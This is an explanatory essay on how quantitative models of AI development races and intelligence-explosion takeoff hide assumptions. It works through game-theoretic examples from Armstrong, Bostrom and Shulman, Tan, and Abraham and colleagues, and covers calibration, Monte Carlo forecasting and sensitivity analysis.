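# Hidden assumptions in quantitative models of AI races and takeoff

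## What these models do and where an assumption can hide

Quantitative models of AI development are sets of equations, or computer programs, that turn assumptions about companies, governments and technology into a number or a recommendation, such as a date, a probability of catastrophe or a best strategy. In an early model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, teams give up some safety to move faster. The recent models come with policy advice, so someone needs to check them.

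These models fall into two families. In a race model, two or more developers choose how fast or how safely to build AI, and each developer's choices affect the others. A takeoff model describes how fast AI capability grows once AI does a large part of AI research.

### A race model, with numbers

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two states each choose once between pausing work on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks) and racing towards it. The model has four inputs: how far one state leads the other, how much better it is to win than to come second (W, from 0 to 1), how uncertain the technology is (σ), and how bad a loss of control would be (C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1). A state that pauses can still win, and its win is always safe. Racing makes a state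 more likely to win, but each win by a racing state carries a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides.

Out come the expected payoffs for every pair of choices. Take two equally capable states, a contest in which the winner takes everything (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) and a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2). The formulas then give one state these payoffs:

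| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| State races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does better by making the same choice as its rival, so there are two equilibria, both pausing and both racing, in which neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. With the other numbers unchanged, both racing is the only equilibrium when C is below about 1.6, and each state pauses whatever its rival does when C is above about 8.9.

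The policy claim follows from the upper part of that range. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest once its leaders believe a loss of control would be bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, leads to the opposite conclusion, that racing is the only rational strategy. In both models, a catastrophe harms everyone, so that feature alone cannot explain why their conclusions differ.

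### Takeoff models, effective compute and Monte Carlo simulation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a world in which AI does all the research that improves AI software. Better software makes the automated workforce effectively larger and faster, which leads to even better software, but each further improvement is harder to find. The number r measures the balance between these two effects. It is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far.

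Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes six months. If r is 1.5, the next two take about 4.8 and 3.8 months, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, they take about 8 and 11 months, and progress slows. Acceleration from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues take their central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, from historical data on three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range "and no other bottlenecks emerged", the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. Ordinary policymaking could not keep up with that, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and to consider requiring companies to report how much of their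 research is already done by AI.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a much larger takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its inputs include the leading company's computing power and staff, and the trend in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The model outputs dates for milestones, including superintelligence and the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the group also recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in that scenario.

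Progress in this model depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company with twice the chips, and software that needs a third of the computation for the same result, has six times the effective compute. Judging whether results are the same requires a measure of capability, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August revision of the model, acknowledges that effective compute is undefined until someone picks one.

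Nobody knows the right values for most of the inputs, so the group uses Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with values drawn at random from stated ranges. In December 2025 one of the group's forecasters, Eli Lifland, got a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, meaning that this happened in about 26 of every 100 runs with Lifland's ranges. All the runs use the same equations, so every run leaves out any cause that the equations leave out. Lifland raised the figure to 30 percent by judgment, in part because the model doesn't include the automation of chip research or chip production.

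### Hazard and calibration

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines the two families. Three companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and for most of their choices, faster research means more danger. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet occurred. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent rather than 12, because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred. The gap widens with larger hazards. In Gan's model the hazards of a full-speed takeoff add up to 1.39, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1.39), or 75 percent.

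Gan took the 75 percent, together with an 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and then set the scale of the hazard so that the model would return 75 percent. Setting parameters so that a model reproduces chosen facts or judgments is called calibration, and it is a normal, legitimate step. But a reader who sees "75 percent" in a summary may well mistake it for a result. Gan's table of inputs marks numbers as fitted, assumed or imposed, which is a practice worth copying.

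### Parameters and structural assumptions

A parameter is a number that a user can change without changing the model's equations. A structural assumption is a choice in the equations, the list of players or the list of causes, and no parameter setting can undo it. The cost of catastrophe, C, is a parameter. The model also assumes that there are two states, that they choose only once, and that the race ends when one of them reaches superintelligence. These assumptions are structural, and Roussel and colleagues list all three among the simplifications that later work might drop. Changing C cannot show what a third state would do, for example, because the model has only two.

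Other fields also distinguish parameters from structure. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) separates parametric uncertainty, which analysts address by changing inputs and running the model again, from structural uncertainty, which comes from the equations' limited ability to represent the real world. Monte Carlo simulation addresses parametric uncertainty. *Comparative analysis of the structures and outcomes of geophysical flow models* (2018) explains that assumptions "cannot be seen as input parameters" because they concern the terms of the governing equations. As a quick test, an assumption is structural if a user cannot undo it without editing the program, whatever numbers they enter.

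The test is harder to apply when a model allows a number to vary but nobody varies it. Roussel and colleagues write s for the chance that a racing state's win is safe. Their formulas accept any s from 0 up to 1, but they publish results only for 0.85, because they derive the remaining 15 percent risk from surveys of AI researchers. The results at other values still matter a good deal, and are easy to calculate from the formulas.

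If the risk of racing in the earlier example falls from 15 percent to 5, so that 0.95 replaces 0.85, and nothing else changes, racing against a pausing rival yields 0.53, compared with 0.50 from pausing. Racing against a racing rival yields 0.38, compared with 0.32 from pausing. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, although both would do better if both paused. Changing that one number creates the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind.

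A lower risk wrecked the moratorium in the earlier case, but it can also help. If the catastrophe is six times as bad as a safe win is good, a 15 percent risk leaves two equilibria, as before, while a 5 percent risk makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. The effect can go either way because s sets both how dangerous racing is and, through the term (1 − s)/σ, how much speed a racer gains, so a state that takes less risk gets less of a head start.

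So s is a parameter, and you can change it without writing a new equation. It looks like part of the structure to someone who has only the published results, because those results don't show its effect. Calling it a parameter and making it one of the first things to vary is sensible. But no value of s can weaken the tie between danger and speed, so that tie is a structural assumption, and testing it means writing a different model.

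### Five hiding places

*Enhance accuracy in Software cost and schedule estimation* (2011) summarises one general list, by Walker and colleagues, of where uncertainty enters a model. The list covers the framing of the problem, inputs, structure, parameters and software bugs. A slightly different list is more useful for race and takeoff models, because so much in them depends on fitted targets and loosely defined milestones.

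1. Causes left out. Until 2026 the AI Futures Model made no allowance for the time it takes to retrain an AI after each software improvement, and when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put that time in, very fast takeoffs became less likely.
2. The shape of a function. Several curves can fit the same past data and part company afterwards: with the December 2025 settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, a plain exponential trend in time horizon in place of a steeper one moves the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034.
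3. A target the model was fitted to. The three companies in Gan's baseline spend half their computing power on research because Gan tuned the strength of their rivalry until they did.
4. The definition of the output. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.
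5. Code that differs from the write-up. Programs contain shortcuts and bugs that a reader of the prose will not meet; one shortcut in the AI Futures Project's code, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* removed, treated today's pace of progress as if AI were not already adding to it, and so brought the Automated Coder forward.

The fourth place is a definition, which is easy to underrate because it looks like a matter of wording. The AI Futures Project had published dates for some time before its forecasters noticed that they did not all mean the same thing by them. Its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, all the dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A minister who studied the equations could still mistake one of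 these dates for an unconditional prediction, because the equations do not show this condition.

### Hidden or merely disputed

An assumption is hidden if a competent reader of the summary could not name it. By that standard the 0.85 is hidden, although Roussel and colleagues state it in the body of their paper and defend it in a footnote. Their abstract gives only the condition that the perceived cost of losing control must rise "sufficiently relative to other parameters". A reader could not infer a 15 percent risk from that, let alone the link between risk and speed.

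Modelers can hide an assumption in this way without bad faith, and even without knowing it. The AI Futures Project found that its earlier forecast, AI 2027, had implicitly assumed that software progress does not get harder as it goes on, and admitted, "We didn't realize this implicit assumption". *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing mathematical models, describes a common pattern in which people weigh assumptions before the analysis begins and the model's own users later forget them.

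A disputed assumption is one that readers can see and may reject. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that people disagree strongly about whether the trend in time horizon bends upward and that the answer can change the predictions vastly, so a sceptic knows what to challenge. A visible assumption can become hidden when others repeat the result without it. Chan and colleagues state the condition "no other bottlenecks" in the same sentence as their tenfold acceleration. If a briefing note shortens this to "ten times faster in eighteen months", readers of the note can't tell that the condition existed.

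### The order of work

To check a model, a reader first lists its assumptions, searching the five hiding places for any that the summary omits. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* recommends an "assumption hunting" attitude, in which most of the scrutiny goes to assumptions that have weak support and a strong effect on the conclusion.

Next, the analyst changes the assumptions that could reverse the conclusion. These often have no slider on the model's website, and changing some of them requires new equations. People outside the modelling team then try to overturn the result in ways the team did not think of. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, ask for both steps, in the form of transparent sensitivity analysis and red-teaming of core assumptions. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

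The last step is to report the result, with its conditions, to whoever will act on it. For the race model above, the reported result would be that a mutual pause can hold between two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, if racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At a 5 percent risk, the catastrophe has to be at least 2.9 times as bad. Reporting only that "a moratorium is in each state's interest" would leave out these conditions.

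## Listing the assumptions of a simple race model

An analyst lists the assumptions behind a conclusion by working back through its derivation and writing down everything each step requires. A short model is best for learning this, because a reader can check every step by hand. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present an eight-page race model and conclude, to their surprise, that the danger of a disaster increases as AI developers know more about each other's capabilities and about their own.

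That conclusion seems to count against policies that make developers reveal how advanced their systems are. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) similarly worried that openness about source code, science "and possibly capability" could tighten competition just as advanced AI arrives.

### The model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which the model draws at random from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

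Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, a slightly more reckless rival can beat even the most capable team, while if µ is 10, the more skilled team wins most races.

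Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium under three conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

### Why a close rival makes the leader less safe

Take public information, and let Δ be the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To win, the runner-up needs the higher score, so its own safety must be below s − Δ. If it goes just below that level, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up can expect (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

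s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can keep its place with any safety level up to Δ/e. A lower level would add risk without helping it win, so it chooses exactly Δ/e, or total safety if the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The leader can't go higher without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth about 0.4 to it, while staying behind is worth only 0.36. At 0.5, both options are worth 0.3, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking.

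The runner-up's safety level also matters, because it stops the leader from adding precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model and gives the runner-up's safety level, which is 0.3 in this example. If the two capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, both teams score 0.2. The leader wins only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the most capable team always wins, which serves as a tie-breaking rule. This assumption is easy to miss but harmless, since the leader could break the tie by cutting safety very slightly.

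### More teams, more enmity, more information

Without information, all teams choose the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, that is one case in n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). With private information, a similar argument gives a team of capability c a safety level of c/(en − e + 1). Both safety levels are capped at 1.

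Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0% | 16% | 19% |

The risk never falls when enmity (e) increases or when the weight on skill (µ) decreases. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With e and µ both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 67 to 83 percent. Under private information, however, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts it from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

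The table supports only part of the headline claim about information. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but moving from private to public information raises the risk in two rows, leaves it unchanged in one and lowers it from 52 to 35 percent in another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract, that public information can be safer when enmity and µ are both low.

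The omission matters because a disclosure rule would normally move developers from private to public information. If developers already know roughly how capable they are, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, where the sign depends on the parameters. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the no-information column is realistic because research groups know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build, so in effect they don't know their own capability. That view was reasonable in 2013, but it is harder to defend for companies that now test their models against each other's every few months.

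### From the derivation to a list

To list a race model's assumptions, an analyst goes back through the derivation and identifies what would make each step fail. The assumptions are that none of these conditions holds. The analyst then notes whether the paper states each assumption and what happens to the conclusion without it.

Dropping an assumption can change the model's estimate of the risk, whether information raises or lowers that risk, or both. Showing that the model overestimates the risk therefore does not by itself show that its conclusion about information is wrong.

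### Safety that costs speed

The runner-up can overtake the leader only because giving up safety raises a team's score, one point for one point. Armstrong and colleagues state this assumption in their definition of the score. If precautions slowed teams half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling every team's capability, so the results are already in the table, in the rows where µ is 2 rather than 1. The risk falls or stays at zero in every case. But the argument for secrecy gets stronger, because at an enmity of 0.4, public information goes from much safer than private information to slightly riskier. If precautions didn't slow teams at all, every team would take them in full and information would make no difference.

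In the simple race model, making safety easier to achieve never does harm, but in other models it can. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose between stronger and safer versions of a technology. Making the strongest version somewhat safer can raise the overall risk, because states then deploy it when they would otherwise have settled for a weaker one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent static model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but whether it makes that AI more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market.

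### One winner, and no luck

The rule that the highest score wins contains two assumptions, both of them in plain view. One is that luck plays no part. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop it by making the chance of winning depend smoothly on the lead in score:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the safety levels under public information approach those of the 2013 model, including the leader's level of Δ/e.

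Adding luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners gives a less certain advantage. It also changes the result about information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information is riskier when m is above about 6, and private information is riskier below that. Two rivals who know they are close have the most to gain from a small cut in safety, so when small leads stop deciding the race, they add precautions more quickly than teams that can't see each other.

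Even without luck, the 2013 formulas give about 49.5 percent for both conditions at those settings. So the harm from public information that Armstrong and colleagues describe arises only if the race is decisive, and even then it may be small.

Whether AI development is decisive in this sense is an empirical question. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers are still searching widely for an idea that works, and high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the United States, believing itself far behind, built up quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They offer only one case for each combination of information and gap, which is enough to illustrate the mechanism but not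 to test it.

The other assumption is that the winner keeps the whole prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, relax it by having every firm promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad for a firm, which affects the firms' choices in the same way as lower enmity. Suppose firms with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes whose gain they regard as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, the firms' effective enmity falls to 0.625, and with a gap of 0.2 the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32.

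Under the pledge, disclosure also lowers the risk. With two firms and a µ of 1, the risk at full enmity was 67 percent whether information was private or public. At an enmity of 0.625, it is 59 percent with private information and 49 percent with public information.

### A risk that only the winner sets

Armstrong and colleagues state in a footnote that only the winning team's safety counts. In their model, a losing team's carelessness does no harm except through the pressure that team puts on the leader.

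Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the risk, as it would if each test of a new technology carried some danger. The risk then rises under all three information conditions, because a state gains less from its own precautions when they cover only part of the danger, and because the state that falls behind has usually taken fewer. For two states with full enmity, a µ of 1, no luck and no information, each state's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 under their formula when the winner's and loser's safety count equally, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. This is a reason to think the original model understates the danger, but it doesn't settle whether the states should know more about each other.

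The model by Stafford and colleagues bears more directly on that. In it, either state can cause the disaster, and each can wait and learn before it deploys anything. When enmity is high and the trailing state still has a fair chance of winning, it gambles on a technology it barely understands, and the risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to win, it holds back, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap.

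Under Δ/e, by contrast, a wider gap always makes the leader safer. Armstrong and colleagues find public information dangerous because it can reveal a close race. That reasoning doesn't always hold if a close race can be safer. Stafford and colleagues don't compare information conditions, though, since each state in their model always sees how much the other knows.

### One decision, and no way to stop

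The model assumes that each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues list a dynamic process among the refinements they left out, and suggest that real teams might reach the same equilibrium gradually, with each cutting safety a little more in response to the others.

The model assumes, without stating it, that the teams have no way to stop. Readers are most likely to miss this assumption because it has no symbol. The model has payoffs for winning, for a rival's success and for disaster, but none for a world in which nobody builds the AI. Including the option to stop would require a fourth payoff. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader expects 0.2 from the race and the runner-up expects 0. Both would prefer to stop if an AI-free world were worth more than 0.2 to each of them. That threshold doesn't seem high when the alternative is an 80 percent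 chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements to move away from the equilibrium, but a model with a single simultaneous choice can't show whether anyone would keep one. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, make this criticism of static models and study a bargain in which the trailing state stops racing in exchange for some of the leader's technology.

When restraint is possible, rivals can also use information to check whether the others are holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder when firms can respond to each other over time. Allowing restraint in the model therefore tends to favour disclosure. The checks may not need to be perfect, since Stafford and Trager find that some technology-sharing bargains survive without perfect checking.

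### Information that nobody chooses to reveal

The model also assumes that teams in the public condition have complete and correct information about everyone's capabilities, and it does not represent how they get it. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same assumption and suggest voluntary disclosure as a subject for later work.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning helps others prepare defences, but it is also a sign that the laboratory is ahead, which may prompt a rival to speed up. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

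Even so, Ding proves that voluntary warnings lower the expected risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward for issuing them is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory issues a warning only when the benefit from better defences outweighs the extra danger from the rival. The guarantee can fail if someone pays laboratories to report, because some will then issue warnings that do more harm than good. This is consistent with the 2013 result, which concerns capabilities that everyone learns whether or not the developers wish it, so we can infer little from that result about voluntary warnings.

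The model also assumes that the teams reason their way to an equilibrium, whereas the human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) turned to unsafe development more readily when they were behind. An analyst could list more assumptions, but can sensibly stop when dropping one no longer changes the conclusion, as with the rule for ties.

### What a simple model is for

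Armstrong and colleagues anticipated many of these complaints. After listing several refinements, they argue that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". In the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), they add that if the results persist in more realistic models, they can guide efforts to make AI safer.

This is a good defence. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) gives sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, and points out that anyone who imagines how events will unfold without writing down a model is still using an implicit one, whose assumptions nobody can check. The 2013 model isolates one mechanism, that a leader who knows a rival is close risks losing the lead by being careful. A reader can derive it in a few lines and see that it depends on the gap and the enmity between the rivals. If the model had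 also included luck, waiting and bargaining, it would have been much harder to tell what was producing the result.

But isolating a mechanism doesn't show that it outweighs the others, and advice about disclosure depends on their combined effect. Armstrong and colleagues' advice is more careful than their abstract. They would encourage teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can hinder building trust, which is one of their suggestions for reducing enmity.

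## Asking who suffers a catastrophe and whether rivals can respond

In the static race model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers cannot stop. Newer models let them hold back, but their results differ on whether the threat of a worse catastrophe makes developers do so. A small game can produce both results.

Two developers can each deploy a powerful AI or wait. Whoever deploys first wins a prize worth 10, unless the AI causes a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.2, and each side loses 100 if one happens. If nobody deploys, both get 0.

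Suppose the rival is going to deploy anyway. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to the developer. Waiting is worth −20, because the rival's AI is just as dangerous and the developer gets no prize. Deploying first is therefore better by 8. The expected loss from catastrophe is 20 either way, so the difference would still be 8 if a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 100.

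If the rival will instead hold back when the developer does, deploying is still worth −12 but waiting is worth 0, so waiting is better. Only deploying now carries an expected loss, which exceeds the expected prize of 8 whenever the loss from a catastrophe is above 40. Above that level, mutual restraint is stable because neither developer gains by deploying alone. Racing is also stable, because each developer still deploys if it expects the other to.

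*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the general rule for a game like this one. Restraint can hold once the chance of catastrophe exceeds prize / (prize + loss). If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival.

The cancellation requires that only the first AI be dangerous. If a second deployment carried its own 20 percent risk, joining a rival that deploys would raise the total risk from 20 to 36 percent. The extra 16 units of expected loss exceed the prize, so waiting would be best whatever the rival did. The post's author makes the same point in a comment.

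### When waiting means coming second

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance researcher David Tan released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, the race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The first player to deploy it ends the game. This leader pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a safe AGI worth V. The follower gets a share S of that value. If the AGI is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are:

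leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Leading is better than following when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold and which doesn't depend on D. Leading has a positive expected payoff when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), the survival threshold, which rises with D. The "suicide region" lies between the two thresholds, where a player deploys even though it expects a net loss.

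Take the small game's numbers, with a deployment cost of 1 and nothing for the follower. The suicide region then runs from 1.25 to 26.25, and the prize of 10 is well inside it. If the loss doubles to 200, the region runs from 1.25 to 51.25. (Tan's published derivative for this widening has the wrong sign, because it subtracts the upper threshold from the lower one, but the region does widen.)

The same algebra also supports the opposite conclusion. Without the deployment cost, the survival threshold is a quarter of D, so a prize of 10 falls below it once D exceeds 40, which is also the condition for stable restraint in the small game. Tan's players therefore rush to ruin in the same cases where they could safely hold back if each expected the other to, and a larger loss makes these cases more common.

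Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same assumption. Tan argues that in a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first keeps the status quo, so a greater loss deters it. The nuclear threshold is (I + (1 − π)D) / π, which is the AGI model's survival threshold with S set to zero. The two cases differ because Tan values waiting at zero in the nuclear case and at −(1 − π)D in the AGI case.

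Tan defends this choice by separating the start of a race from its end. Once a race is under way, Tan argues, a rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The older literature on preemption offers some support. If everyone knows that deployment will one day be profitable, each player expects the rival to deploy then and gains by moving slightly earlier. The rival can reason the same way, so the date keeps getting earlier until leading is worth no more than following. This argument is serious if nobody can see or answer a rival's preparations. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could change the result, because a leader who knows that its rival is far from ready can weigh costs and benefits again and wait.

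Even when the rival is sure to deploy, only the size of the loss cancels out. The probability of catastrophe still matters, and raising it from 20 to 50 percent raises the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 2. Tan lists equal losses for both players as one of the model's simplifications, but the size of the loss cancels out without that assumption, because each player compares its own loss from leading with its own loss from following. A country with more to lose therefore races just as readily.

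The cancellation requires each player to believe that the rival's AI is exactly as safe as its own. A player who believes its own AI is 10 percentage points safer has an extra reason to deploy, worth 10 when the loss is 100 and 20 when the loss is 200. Greater danger then speeds up the race, an effect that Tan calls the saviour premium. If a player instead thinks the rival's AI is safer, greater danger gives it more reason to hold back.

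Because the result depends on the payoffs, Tan wants to change them. Regulators could make the leader post collateral, which it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. In Tan's formula, a liability of D would raise the preemption threshold in the example to 26.25, where the leader breaks even. A liability of 2D would raise it to 51.25, where the two players together break even, as would guaranteeing the follower about 49 percent of the prize. Tan admits that nobody could post enough collateral to cover global ruin, but argues that smaller amounts would still help. Tan expects little from voluntary pauses or "warning shots" (smaller disasters that alert people to the danger) because they don't change the payoffs.

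Developers race at a loss in Tan's model, and firms also do so in the static model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues when the market is large enough.

### When both sides can choose a slower pace

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also assume that a catastrophe hurts both sides, but they find that a large enough loss can make cooperation stable. In their RAND model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country then develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a baseline country facing an accelerating one wins with probability x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

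With A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.3, one country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 3 − c |
| Accelerate | 7 − c | 5 − c |

Tan's cancellation occurs in the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates and accelerating is better by 2 however large c is. In the left-hand column, c appears only once, so it doesn't cancel. If c is below 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2, neither country gains by accelerating alone when both are at the baseline pace, but neither gains by slowing down alone when both are accelerating. The general threshold for c is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

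Abraham and colleagues describe this condition as the cost exceeding the first-mover advantage, but their formula sets a much lower threshold. In the example, the advantage is 10 but the threshold is only 2, because accelerating raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

The threshold is also low because a country loses little by holding back. A baseline country still has an even chance of building AGI first, whereas a developer who holds back in the small game gives up the prize altogether. Any danger already present at the baseline pace cancels from all four cells, so c measures only the extra danger of haste. Since one country always builds AGI in the model, a government can't use it to judge whether a ban would hold.

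Another assumption is that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions to relax, and it matters more than most of the others. If two created twice the danger, the bottom right cell would be 5 − 2c. For c above 2, the baseline pace would then be best whatever the rival did, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, so a rival can respond. Suppose that AGI arrives with probability 0.1 in each round, that the pace doesn't affect earnings before then, and that both countries will accelerate for good if either one does. A country that accelerates first then has a head start for only one round, with a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in that round. By their formula, the cost needed for cooperation falls from 2 to 0.2. This works only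 if each country can see what the other did, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

They kept the model simple to give policymakers a common starting point, with few enough parameters to separate the technology's own risks from those that coordination could remove. They call it "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but the model already makes cooperation possible by assuming that both countries can still choose whether to accelerate, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given.

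### When firms can slow down and speed up again

Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when profit-seeking firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention, so in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) they let two firms change speed at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Danger depends on d, the distance by which the more capable firm is above that threshold. The hazard is:

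λ(d) = 0 if d ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(d) if d > 0

Here λ₀ is a possible jump at the threshold. The function φ starts at zero, never falls, and never gets steeper as d grows. Until a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), with α greater than β. Fudenberg and Koh chose this form for convenience, since it leaves the safety threshold as the only thing that changes the firms' situation over time. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

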